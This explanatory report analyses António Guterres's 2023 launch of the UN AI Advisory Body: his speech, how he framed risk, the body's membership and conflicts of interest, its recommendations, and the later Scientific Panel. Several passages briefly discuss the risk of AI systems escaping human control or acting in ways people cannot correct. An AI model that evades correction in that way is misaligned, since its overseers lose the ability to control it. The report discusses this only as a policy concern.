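# António Guterres's launch of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, 26 October 2023

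## What Guterres announced and how he described the risks of AI

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, launched the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence at a press conference in New York on 26 October 2023. He convened the group of 39 experts to advise on how countries might govern AI together. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their employers or governments. According to the UN press release *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023), the group would first meet the next day. Its preliminary recommendations were due at the end of 2023 and its final ones in the summer of 2024. The group published its preliminary report in December 2023 and its final report in September 2024, both titled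 *Governing AI for Humanity*.

The United Nations Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's "chief administrative officer", along with any other functions its main organs entrust to him. Governments do not have to obey him, but he can speak, commission advice and bring people together on his own authority, and he did all three in launching the Advisory Body. Treaties and new agencies require action by the member states. When a reporter asked about a possible AI agency at a press conference on 12 June 2023, Guterres said that only member states could create one (transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*).

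The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals, on matters such as poverty, health and climate, that UN member states set in 2015 for 2030 as part of the 2030 Agenda. The Summit of the Future was a meeting of world leaders planned for September 2024, where Guterres wanted them to adopt the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. His April 2023 policy brief, *A Global Digital Compact* (United Nations, 2023), outlined the agreement as a set of principles, objectives and actions based on human rights. The Advisory Body had tight deadlines because its advice had to reach the negotiators before the summit to be of much use.

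### From a 2020 proposal to the launch

Guterres had proposed an advisory body on AI three years earlier, in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020). He issued the roadmap that June to follow up the report of a 20-member panel on digital cooperation, led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, which he had convened in 2018. He wrote that developing countries were largely absent from the main international forums on AI, that more than 160 sets of AI principles existed with no common platform to bring them together, and that public administrations lacked the expertise to oversee the technology or use it well. He proposed that the body be "multi-stakeholder", the UN's word for including companies, universities and civil society as well as governments.

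In 2020, Guterres had in mind a body whose members would be institutions: member states, UN entities, interested companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. The April 2023 brief listed creating the body among the actions for member states to take. By June he had decided to create it himself, with individuals as members. The most likely reason is speed, since a body that governments establish has to wait for them to agree on it, and Britain had already announced an AI summit for the autumn. The drawback was that no government had committed itself to anything by the time the experts met.

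On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first debate on AI. In his speech there, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls for a new UN entity. He named as possible models the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. He called the advisory board "a first step" and said it would report on options by the end of the year.

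Recruitment took longer than planned. On 9 August, the office of the Envoy on Technology, the Secretary-General's senior official for digital matters, announced a public call for experts in an email that Moreira forwarded to a mailing list (*UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body*, 2023). People could nominate themselves, and the call closed on 31 August, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. On 19 September, Guterres promised to appoint the members that month (United Nations, *Address to the General Assembly*, 2023). He announced them five weeks later, on 26 October, leaving them about nine weeks to produce their first recommendations. Verdict noted that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI safety institute the same day.

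### The argument of the speech

The speech runs to only about 600 words, and most of them belong to a single line of reasoning.

Guterres began by saying that AI had made an extraordinary advance within a year, and he mentioned chatbots, voice cloning and image generators. He then said an app had produced a video of him giving a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak. The version he delivered to reporters, Guterres's *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, adds that the lips matched the words exactly. The prepared text, the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), omits that detail. A tool that lets a speaker reach a Chinese audience will also let a forger fake a speech by him, and Guterres offered the video as an example of both the promise and the danger of AI.

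He next claimed that the benefits could be very large, above all for poorer countries. AI could help predict crises, extend health and education services, and let developing economies skip outdated technologies. He said the 2030 Agenda was "in deep trouble" and that AI could help turn that around. This is the weakest step in his argument. He gave no estimate and named no goal that AI had already brought closer. Five weeks earlier, he had also described the problem mostly as a lack of money. He had told the General Assembly that Africa spent more on debt interest than on healthcare, and had asked for an extra 500 billion dollars a year for the goals. If debt and missing finance are what hold a country back, better software can help only slightly until somebody deals with them.

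Guterres said the benefits would come only if people used AI responsibly and everyone had access to it. Expertise was then concentrated in "a handful of companies and countries", which he said could deepen global inequality if left unaddressed. The evidence for this concentration is much better. In the April brief, Guterres had cited UN trade figures showing that the United States and China held half of the world's largest data centres and 70 per cent of its AI talent.

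Finally, Guterres listed the harms of AI: misinformation and disinformation, entrenched bias and discrimination, surveillance, fraud and other violations of human rights. He added that malicious use could undermine trust in institutions, weaken social cohesion and threaten democracy. For all these reasons, he said, the world needed a global conversation on governing AI that drew on many disciplines and many kinds of participant, with the Advisory Body as its starting point.

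Guterres's premises support his call for a conversation, which is a modest request. They do less to show why it should be global or why the UN should host it, since national law already covers fraud and discrimination, and the European Union was negotiating its own AI law. He gave the missing reasons on other occasions. He had told the Security Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world leaving very little trace. At the British summit a week after the launch, he argued that separate initiatives would leave gaps and that a universal forum would keep any one group of countries from dominating. The concentration of expertise is a further reason, which he left implicit. A country with no AI companies can regulate what happens on its own territory, but it has little say over how foreign developers build their systems.

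Reporters at the launch asked how the experts would tackle disinformation when governance lagged so far behind the technology. *New UN Advisory Body aims to harness AI for the common good* (UN News) records the reply of Amandeep Singh Gill, the Envoy on Technology, that the members would bring the latest expertise and so narrow the gap. They may well improve understanding, but it is less clear that they would improve enforcement. *UN chief terrified of AI becoming a 'monster' of hate and lies* (Lederer, 2023) reports that when Guterres proposed a voluntary code of conduct for digital platforms in June, Heidi Beirich of the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism objected that voluntary codes had already failed and that the remedy was legislation, which the UN cannot pass. Her objection applies equally to an advisory body.

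### What he meant by risk

In the speech, Guterres used "risks" as the opposite of "benefits", saying the world should maximise the benefits and contain and diminish the risks. He did not define the word, but in this sense a risk is any way in which AI may hurt people or institutions, whether or not the harm has started. Engineers and insurers usually mean some combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and he gave neither. He used the word more strictly at the British summit, where he described widening inequality as "not a risk; it's a reality".

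Such a broad word covers dangers that have different causes and call for different remedies. Misuse means using a working system to do harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice. Unequal access is a danger even when systems work as intended and nobody abuses them, because the gains go to people and countries that are already ahead. Loss of control means that a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend and that people cannot correct or stop it. The UK government divided the risks differently that September, when it told the General Assembly that the main risks of frontier AI (the most capable systems) came from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". People usually expect loss of control to result from misalignment.

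On 26 October Guterres spoke about the misuse of AI and unequal access to it. He also listed bias, which fits neither category. Software can discriminate without anyone misusing it, so bias is a defect, closer to what the British called misadventure. He did not mention loss of control. He came closest with the phrase "Without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", before turning to malicious use.

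With that clause, Guterres left the most severe risks of AI out of the speech, whatever their cause. These include both AI escaping human control and catastrophic misuse, such as someone using AI to help build a biological weapon.

### A different view of extreme risk, or a different emphasis?

In other remarks in 2023, Guterres described severe risks from AI. In June he told reporters that scientists had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously". In July he warned the Security Council that malicious use of AI could cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", called malfunctioning systems a huge concern, and described the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology as deeply alarming. He added that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". In September he said that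 generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request, might lead the world into "more danger than we can control".

On 2 November, a week after the launch, Guterres spoke at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. His speech, *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit* (Guterres, 2023), set out three areas for action. The first was today's threats. He said companies had released powerful models with little thought for safety, and that each release raised the risk that criminals or terrorists could use AI, that it could damage security and information, "that people could lose control of it" and that it could develop in unintended directions. The second area was long-term harm, from lost jobs to new weapons and the malicious combination of AI with biotechnology. The third was inequality, and he cited a report that placed no African country in the top 50 for AI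 preparedness.

The October speech arguably came closest to what Guterres thought. People tend to use the word "doomsday" for fears they find overblown. When he brought up extinction, he attributed the warning to scientists in June and to AI's creators in July. In both June and September, he immediately followed the warning with a reminder that digital technology was already doing damage. At Bletchley, where people had come to discuss the most capable systems, he gave loss of control a single clause and inequality a third of his programme. UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) omitted that clause from its summary.

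However, Guterres also expressed concern about loss of control in his own voice. Asked in June for his personal assessment, he replied that the possible removal of human agency "for me is the central question", and he spoke of the need to avoid creating "a monster that nobody will be able to control". In July he told the Council that the UN had a mandate to deal with long-term global risks and that AI posed "just such a risk". He raised loss of control before the launch and again a week after it, so he probably had not decided in October that such fears were fanciful.

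The audience explains much of the variation. The Security Council deals with peace and security, and Bletchley was a summit on AI safety. In New York, Guterres was introducing a body that would advise governments, most of which had no leading AI company and wanted access to the technology. He had made a similar adjustment earlier in 2023 for a UN summit on the beneficial uses of AI. In *Urging Creation of Guardrails, Secretary-General Tells AI for Good Summit*, he illustrated the experts' warnings with autonomous weapons and disinformation, then went straight on to the SDGs.

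If Guterres played down extreme risk for his audience in New York, he may also have played it up for the one at Bletchley. His formal speeches are the work of his office as much as his own, so his unscripted answers in June are the best evidence of what he thought. He said then that the prospect of catastrophe should not distract from people dying today because of what happens online, but that the world must still do everything possible to keep AI under human control. Nothing he said in October contradicts that, so the difference is better read as one of emphasis. His worry about "human agency" was broader than the fear of a superhuman system escaping its makers, since his usual example was weapons that kill without a human decision. He never put a probability on catastrophe, so how much weight he gave it is a guess.

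The emphasis mattered because different dangers call for different institutions. IAEA-style inspections make sense against something that one laboratory or state could unleash on everybody, but they would do little about biased software or lies on social media. In July Guterres had spoken of existential risk and welcomed a UN entity that would administer "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". In October he spoke of disinformation and unequal access, and asked for a conversation without mentioning an agency. He may not have wanted to prejudge the advice he had just commissioned, and the Advisory Body's terms of reference, which set its tasks and limits, did contain a clause on the subject. He also knew the difficulties, having told the Security Council that powerful models were already in public hands and that private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic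 technologies. *The UN takes on AI* (Nover, 2023), published the week after the launch, argued that the UN had long experience of restraining nuclear and chemical weapons but much less authority over powerful or rogue software.

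## Who sat on the Advisory Body and what it was asked to do

The Advisory Body's one-page terms of reference appear in its final report, the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Guterres convened the experts for one year, which he could extend. They had to deliver a first report, on the options for governing AI internationally, by 31 December 2023 and a second by 31 August 2024. The second "may provide detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency. The word "may" left the members free to design an agency, argue against one or ignore the subject.

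The experts also had to avoid duplicating other forums and to "fully respect current UN structures as well as national, regional, and industry prerogatives". Governments have prerogatives, or rights that belong to them alone, because they make the law on their own territory. It is much less clear what prerogatives the AI industry has in the governance of AI, and the terms do not define them. The phrase may refer only to technical standards, which company engineers help to write. Even so, it was odd to promise this to the industry before the experts had discussed the rules for it.

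The terms provided for 38 members and a "member Secretary", which is why some accounts, such as CADE's *UN Secretary-General initiates High-Level Advisory Body on AI governance*, count 38 experts and others 39. The extra member was almost certainly Amandeep Singh Gill, the Envoy on Technology, whose office also provided the secretariat. The UN had earlier planned for no more than 32 experts, according to its web page *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

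Donors paid for the work, as the terms required. In November 2023 Gill's office applied for 357,581 dollars from a UN fund that pools donors' money. About 70 per cent of the request was for travel. The application, the UN's *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists ten risks to the project, which do not include conflicts of interest among the members. Officials gave the highest rating to the risk that taking money from funders "not aligned with UN values" would damage the UN's reputation.

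### How the UN chose them

Member states and anyone who answered the public call of August 2023 could nominate candidates. The UN secretariat's draft slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*, report more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, while the UN web page about the body reports over 2,000 nominations. Both figures can be right if some people were nominated more than once. About one candidate in fifty got a seat.

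Guterres formally selected the members, but Gill's office did most of the sifting. A senior UN official told reporters the day before the launch that the office had picked the group with input from others, including UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organisation (Henshall, 2023, *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, TIME). According to the funding application, the UN's human rights office jointly ran the process, and the organisers invited UN Women to help.

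The United Nations said it would judge nominees on their "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute". In a joint letter, Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 28 civil society groups objected that the UN had not defined suitability or published the body's planned composition. They also thought three weeks was too short for civil society networks to agree on joint candidates, since each network would have to form a committee, run its own call and review the results. They asked for six more weeks, published criteria and a published list of nominations. They also asked for guaranteed civil society seats, because the call had said only that civil society experts "may" be included. Civil society did get seats, but the UN did not extend the deadline.

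### Sorting the list

*Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), which the UN published on launch day, lists every member's name and post, and a country for everyone except Gill. The table groups the 39 members by the first employer or public office listed in that document. It counts regulators, parliaments and courts as public office, puts research institutes with universities, and puts members without a listed employer with non-profits.

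| Employer or office | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 15 | Abramova, Benanti, Dignum, Ema, Hall, Krause, Martinez Posse, Myllymäki, Ndiaye, Nelson, Ramlal, Ruttkamp-Bloem, Schaake, Zeng, Zhang |
| Public office | 9 | Al-Abdulkarim, Al Olama, Aranha, Artigas, Christmann, He, Ko, Thigo, Viveros Álvarez |
| Non-profits and independents | 8 | Balicer, Birhane, Dad, Dhar, Farahat, Harfoush, Sharma, Tallinn |
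| Companies | 6 | Bremmer (Eurasia Group), Crampton (Microsoft), Kitano (Sony), Manyika (Google), Murati (OpenAI), Rajani (Hugging Face) |
| United Nations | 1 | Gill |

A few members could be placed in a different category. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim sits in Saudi Arabia's Shura Council but also teaches computer science, and Ran Balicer helps run a large Israeli health service. The categories also leave out second roles. Wendy Hall counts as an academic, but her biography in the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* says she advises several governments and numerous global companies.

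Three members came from leading AI developers: James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google; Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI; and Natasha Crampton, who runs Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. The two members from China were academics, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. The body included no one from a Chinese company and no serving official of the Chinese or American government. Of the three American members, one ran a consultancy, one ran a foundation and one held a research chair. Jaan Tallinn of Estonia, co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had the only listed affiliation devoted to threats to humanity's survival.

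The body had 20 women and 19 men. According to a UN transcript, Guterres told reporters at Davos in January 2024 that half the members came from the North and half from the South. That was about right by nationality. If the South means Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, 18 of the 38 members with a listed country came from the South, and Gill, a former Indian ambassador, makes 19. The South's share was smaller by place of employment. Manyika is listed under Zimbabwe, Abeba Birhane under Ethiopia, Nazneen Rajani under India and Maria Vanina Martinez Posse under Argentina, but all four worked for institutions based in the United States or Spain, which leaves 14 of the 18. All six members from companies worked for American or Japanese firms.

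The leadership was even more lopsided, as all four leaders worked in Europe or the United States. Manyika co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, as ITWeb Africa's *Google exec Manyika to co-chair UN's AI advisory body* (2023) reported. The co-rapporteurs, who usually oversee the drafting in such groups, were Ian Bremmer of Eurasia Group and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University.

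### Executives advising on rules for their own industry

Under its terms, the body was to offer "expert and independent" contributions and to include the private sector. Those aims conflict when an executive of Google, OpenAI or Microsoft advises on how the world should govern their own company. Asked about conflicts of interest, the UN official whom Henshall quoted replied that "impartiality will come about organically" because the members would bring their various interests to the same discussion.

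This argument has some merit. Six company members could not outvote the other 33, and developers know things about their own systems that a panel without them would have to guess. But interests only cancel out where they conflict, and a minister who wants investment may agree completely with an executive who wants light regulation. Position also matters more than numbers, and Manyika, one of the six, was a co-chair. Even if the interests did balance, readers of the reports could not verify this.

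The final report is mixed evidence on whether the executives softened the text. The members wrote that the concentration of decision-making in the AI technology sector "cannot be justified", which is not a position one would expect from the companies. None of their seven recommendations would bind a company to anything, but this is weak evidence of softening, because one would expect the same from any body advising the UN, which has no power to regulate companies.

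In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024), David Kaye, a law professor who had held a UN expert mandate, drew a different lesson from corporate influence. He pointed out that major companies already enjoy special access, so a process run only by states would not keep them out. He wanted future institutions to give civil society and technical experts accredited seats and the right to chair meetings. He also noticed that the interim report spoke of multistakeholder "collaboration", which promises less than multistakeholder governance, where outsiders share in running things. His concern was that multistakeholder bodies may not go far enough. He seems right about access, but giving advocacy groups seats doesn't by itself make corporate members more disinterested.

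*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes several more ordinary safeguards at other international bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' interests in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses them before meetings, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a committee that reviews them in confidence. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the Advisory Body, and the paper criticises its successor, the Scientific Panel, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed from more than 2,600 candidates, according to a UN statement. The paper argues that disclosure is not enough without rules on when a member must step aside. The Advisory Body's terms of reference required neither disclosure nor rules of that kind.

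The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a stricter remedy for the new panel, in which experts with no direct ties to industry or government write the reports and industry sits on a separate council that can review them. That rule would have kept Manyika, Murati, Crampton and the nine holders of public office from drafting the Advisory Body's report. The report would have been more independent, but governments would probably have found it easier to ignore.

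The UN has continued to involve executives in its work on AI. In July 2026, it and its telecommunications agency, the ITU, convened a commission on AI under Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). The news site Common Dreams described the commission as "full of Big Tech executives". Manyika is a commissioner, according to ITU's *Commissioner — James Manyika*.

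Gill's office also had an interest in the body's work. It chose the members, staffed their secretariat and, under the funding application, had to approve all communications about their work. Gill also had a seat himself. In *UN Attempts AI Power Grab*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, the former US Commerce Department official Fiona Alexander suspected the UN of trying to expand its power. She complained that the body's core proposals had appeared in the draft Global Digital Compact while its members were still debating them. Guterres had told the Davos reporters that the UN had "no power and no money, which is an enormous advantage", because it left the organisation with no interests to protect. But an organisation without power or money may seek both, and the final report did recommend a new AI office close to the Secretary-General. Manyika said Guterres's only instruction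 had been to be independent, ambitious and bold.

### Personal capacity and majority consensus

Because the members served in a personal capacity, a Russian professor and a German official could agree on a sentence without a foreign ministry approving it. Guterres said at Davos that he had been surprised how much consensus was possible when nobody politicised the discussion. Employers were protected too, since Google did not have to stand behind what Manyika signed. But the members' agreement committed nobody else, and members speaking personally still had a financial interest in their employers through their salaries and perhaps shares. Guterres blurred the distinction between serving personally and representing an institution when he described the members as "representing governments, the private sector, the academia, the civil society". Members could also change jobs. In the UN's later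 list, Artigas is a former secretary of state, and Rajani, who had been at Hugging Face, runs her own AI company.

The final report represents a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point, so no single member, including any executive, could veto the text. The report gives no votes or dissents, so a reader cannot tell whether the majority on a given point was 20 or 38, or whether Tallinn and the three developers' executives agreed. Tucker and colleagues made the same complaint about the Scientific Panel's first report and asked the panel to set out competing views where members disagree.

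### Meetings, consultations and disagreements

The members first met online on 27 October 2023, then in person in New York on 7 and 8 December, in Geneva from 11 to 13 March 2024 and in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. Between meetings they split into working groups on opportunities, on risks and on aspects of governance. Manyika told the Davos reporters that by one count they had held 400 meetings in just over two months. The UN slides record a little over 40 working group meetings, so if his figure was accurate, it must have included many informal conversations.

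Consultation took up much of the first half of 2024. The secretariat counted more than 250 written submissions and over 2,000 people consulted. It also organised "deep dives", expert sessions on single subjects such as education, farming, faith, or peace and security. An annex to the final report lists 47 outside engagements by region. It labels fifteen as Europe and seven as North America, but only three as Latin America and two as Africa. Another ten were global, and some of the European events had a wider reach, including a dialogue with the African Union. Even so, the spread was poor for a body whose best argument was that other initiatives had left out the Global South. Manyika had said at Davos that he expected a key meeting in East Africa, probably Kenya, but all three in-person meetings of the full body took place elsewhere.

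CEPA's Alexander called the consultations "seemingly perfunctory" and thought the members had ignored most if not all of the feedback. The second criticism is too strong. Kaye complained in February 2024 that the interim report never mentioned the UN's human rights office, and the final report lists it among the bodies that could contribute to a policy dialogue. However, he had asked for the office to have a central role, and his article may not have prompted the change. The consultation totals don't show how often a comment changed a recommendation.

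The best account of the members' disagreements comes from that January press encounter, where a Financial Times reporter asked what they had argued about. Manyika said first that members from the South tended to be optimistic about AI and worried about being left out of it. Some members had also wanted to concentrate on long-term risks and others on present ones, but he said that debate did not last very long because the group "got very practical". Hiroaki Kitano of Sony described it all as a learning process. Both were speaking beside Guterres at an event to promote their work, so they had good reason to play down the disagreements.

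Members had also argued about how soon to name an institution. Some wanted to "put a marker down" in the interim report, fearing that nobody would care about it otherwise. Schaake thought it inappropriate to announce, after about six weeks of meetings, that they knew how to govern AI globally. Her side won, and the interim report set out the functions that international governance should perform and left the choice of institutions for later, an approach Manyika summed up as "form follows function".

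## The governance gaps and the seven recommendations

The Advisory Body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after the launch. Its members had agreed that there was a "global governance deficit" in AI. Governments and companies had issued many principles for AI, but compliance was mostly voluntary, and people harmed by an AI system often had nobody to hold to account.

The report's five guiding principles were that AI governance should include and benefit everyone, serve the public interest, develop in step with rules for data, be universal and open to many kinds of participant, and rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the SDGs. Kaye thought these too general to guide the UN's work until somebody spelled them out. That seems right, since a company that wants light regulation and a campaigner who wants a ban could both claim to serve the public interest.

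In its press release, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) called a list of seven functions the report's "central piece". The members ordered the functions by "hardness", roughly how much authority over governments each would need. The softest was scanning for new developments and building scientific consensus. The next three were making different countries' rules compatible, mediating between technical standards and safety frameworks, and helping people develop and test AI across borders. The fifth was sharing data, computing power and talent for the SDGs, and the sixth was reporting and peer review. The hardest was writing norms and making governments and companies comply with them.

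Leaving the choice of institutions for later, as Schaake's side had wanted, let people first agree on what needed doing and then ask whether an existing organisation already did it. The members accepted that the UN need not do everything itself. But waiting also delayed the most contentious question, which was who would have the power to enforce anything.

### Three kinds of gap

In its final report of 19 September 2024, the advisory body divided the governance deficit into gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. Representation gaps exist when countries have no part in the discussions that shape the rules. Coordination gaps arise when separate initiatives produce incompatible rules or standards.

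The UN had coordination gaps of its own. A UN list of selected documents contains 29 specifically about AI, none of them binding, and 27 older instruments that might apply to AI, such as human rights treaties. Of the older instruments, 23 are binding, but someone has to work out how they apply to AI. UNESCO deals with education ministries and the ITU with telecommunications ministries, so no agency covers the whole subject.

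Implementation gaps are failures to turn commitments into results. The members used the term for two different problems. Nobody checks whether governments and companies keep their promises, and poorer countries lack the skills, data and computing power to use AI well. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country, although the members admitted that most of those clusters lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. The seven recommendations do much more about the shortage of resources than about broken promises, and none gives anybody the job of checking whether governments and companies keep their word.

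### Counting the countries left out

The main evidence for the representation gap is a chart of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. They are the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and of the G20, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them, 68 had joined some, and 118 had joined none.

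The seven countries in the first of those numbers are the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other country could have joined all seven sampled initiatives, because one of them is a statement by G7 ministers, so the number is less striking than it looks.

The count of 118 countries is more informative. It includes 48 of the 54 African countries, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one in Eastern Europe and none in the Western group. Even if the choice of initiatives was somewhat arbitrary, another fair sample would be unlikely to reverse this pattern.

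However, the sample leaves out UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, one on safe and trustworthy AI and one on capacity-building. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so if joining a consensus counts as taking part, adding either one would reduce the 118 to zero.

The members disclosed the omission, and it is defensible if the question is whether the other groups could substitute for the UN. The chart shows that they could not, but it does not show that 118 countries had no say in AI governance at all. What the chart omits also weakens the suggestion that governments needed something new before they could agree universally on AI, because they had just done so twice. The members replied that the UN had texts on AI but no regular forum for discussing it.

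The chart does not distinguish countries that were excluded from countries that chose not to join. Several of the initiatives are open to more countries. The advisory body's members acknowledged this but doubted that enough countries would join quickly enough. The chart also omits regional work, such as the African Union's, and counts only governments. The civil society groups that wrote to the UN with Global Partners Digital in 2023 wanted guaranteed seats of their own, which universal membership for states does not provide.

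### The case for a universal forum

In December 2023, Bremmer (2023) and fellow members wrote that only the UN had the "inclusive legitimacy" to organise a global response. Their argument starts from the fact that AI crosses borders. Developers use minerals, data and chips from many countries and sell the resulting systems in many more, while a national regulator's authority stops at the border. They added that a leading AI company often has more influence over how people use its systems than most countries acting alone. This is true, but it shows only that countries need to cooperate, which they could do in small groups.

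The second premise is that the existing groups exclude most states, which the chart supports, subject to the qualifications above. To justify a universal forum, the members also had to show that this exclusion matters. They argued that it is unfair, because people should have a say over technology that affects them, and self-defeating, because countries outside the rules could undercut them on safety or rights.

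The appeal to fairness is stronger than the claim that exclusion is self-defeating. The members pointed out that subjects such as access to computing power get little attention in the main initiatives, as one would expect if the countries that lack it are absent. Whether exclusion is self-defeating depends on the kind of danger. A ban needs support from almost every country if anyone can run a harmful system cheaply, but if only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, the countries that host them could restrain them without the other 180 or so. The members noted this tension in a footnote, writing that any given AI system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced ones get more expensive.

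Universal forums are also slow because nearly 200 governments have to agree. The members responded mostly by keeping their proposals modest. They called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable" and wanted a light network that would work alongside the smaller summits and could itself meet in smaller, rotating groups. This makes agreement easier but gives the forum few decisions to make.

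The UN's scientific panel published its first report 22 months after the advisory body's members recommended creating the panel. The scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley, chaired by the same scientist, had an interim version ready in about six months.

The harder objection is that a few states host the leading developers, so an agreement among them would achieve more than a discussion among 193. The members replied that the smaller groups were unstable. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 but not the ministerial statement at Seoul six months later. The members also argued that rivals need a permanent place to talk, especially before a crisis. This is a good reason to have a forum, although a forum works only if the rivals want to use it. The two Assembly resolutions encouraged the members, who read them as a sign that the leading AI nations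 accepted the need for wider representation. The United States had led the first resolution, but by 2026 it was voting against the UN's panel.

### What became of the recommendations

The members published their final report three days before world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future. Diplomats had already negotiated most of the compact, so the interim report and the members' briefings had more chance to influence it than the final report did. In the compact, governments committed to establishing a scientific panel and starting a global dialogue. They also asked Guterres to propose voluntary ways of financing AI capacity-building, taking the idea of a global fund into account, and called on standards organisations to work together.

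| Recommendation | What the members proposed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 30 to 50 independent experts, reporting every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks | Working, with 40 members |
| Policy dialogue | Governments and others meeting twice a year alongside existing UN meetings | Working, but once a year |
| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI, and a place to debate them | Partly in place: standards bodies opened a shared database in 2025 |
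| Capacity development network | Linked centres offering training, computing power and data | Scattered programmes, but apparently no single network of the kind proposed |
| Global fund for AI | Money and donated computing power for countries that cannot obtain them otherwise | Guterres is seeking contributions; the fund does not appear to have opened |
| Global AI data framework | Shared principles and model contracts for the data used to train AI | Not adopted; a UN working group is discussing data governance in general |
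| AI office | A small office reporting to the Secretary-General and supporting the other six | Created in January 2025 with a wider digital remit |

### The Scientific Panel

Governments needed almost a year to agree on how the panel and the dialogue would work. The General Assembly established both by consensus in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. It kept the panel's members as independent experts serving in a personal capacity, gave them three-year terms and allowed no more than two from any one country. It restricted the panel to non-military matters and required its reports to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the experts may explain the likely effects of different policies but may not tell governments which to choose.

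Guterres had picked the Advisory Body himself, but he could only recommend members for the panel, and the Assembly appointed them. In February 2026 it approved his list of 40 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The previous September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This is wrong as a description of the panel, which controls nothing and cannot recommend a policy. A more reasonable worry is that its findings may later become the basis for rules, which is also what its supporters hope.

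Letting governments choose the scientists carries a different risk. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warned that such panels lose their authority if they lose a fragile balance. He argued that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need to be free of political influence to be believed.

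The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who also led the report Britain commissioned, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. The preliminary report covers seven areas, including the science of AI and its effects on security, jobs, human rights and children. According to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the panel found that the complexity of tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months.

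That pace makes the panel's main warning to governments more pressing. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that policymakers need evidence to act well, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Bengio said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

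Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the report's definition of AI. The definition resembles those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, but he argued that the panel's wording makes the people who design and build the systems even less visible, and that governments may copy the omission into policy. He also quoted, with approval, the report's statement that harm comes mainly from "design and deployment decisions". The omission may do little damage, because a law can hold developers responsible even if the definition doesn't mention them, but the panel could fix it in one sentence.

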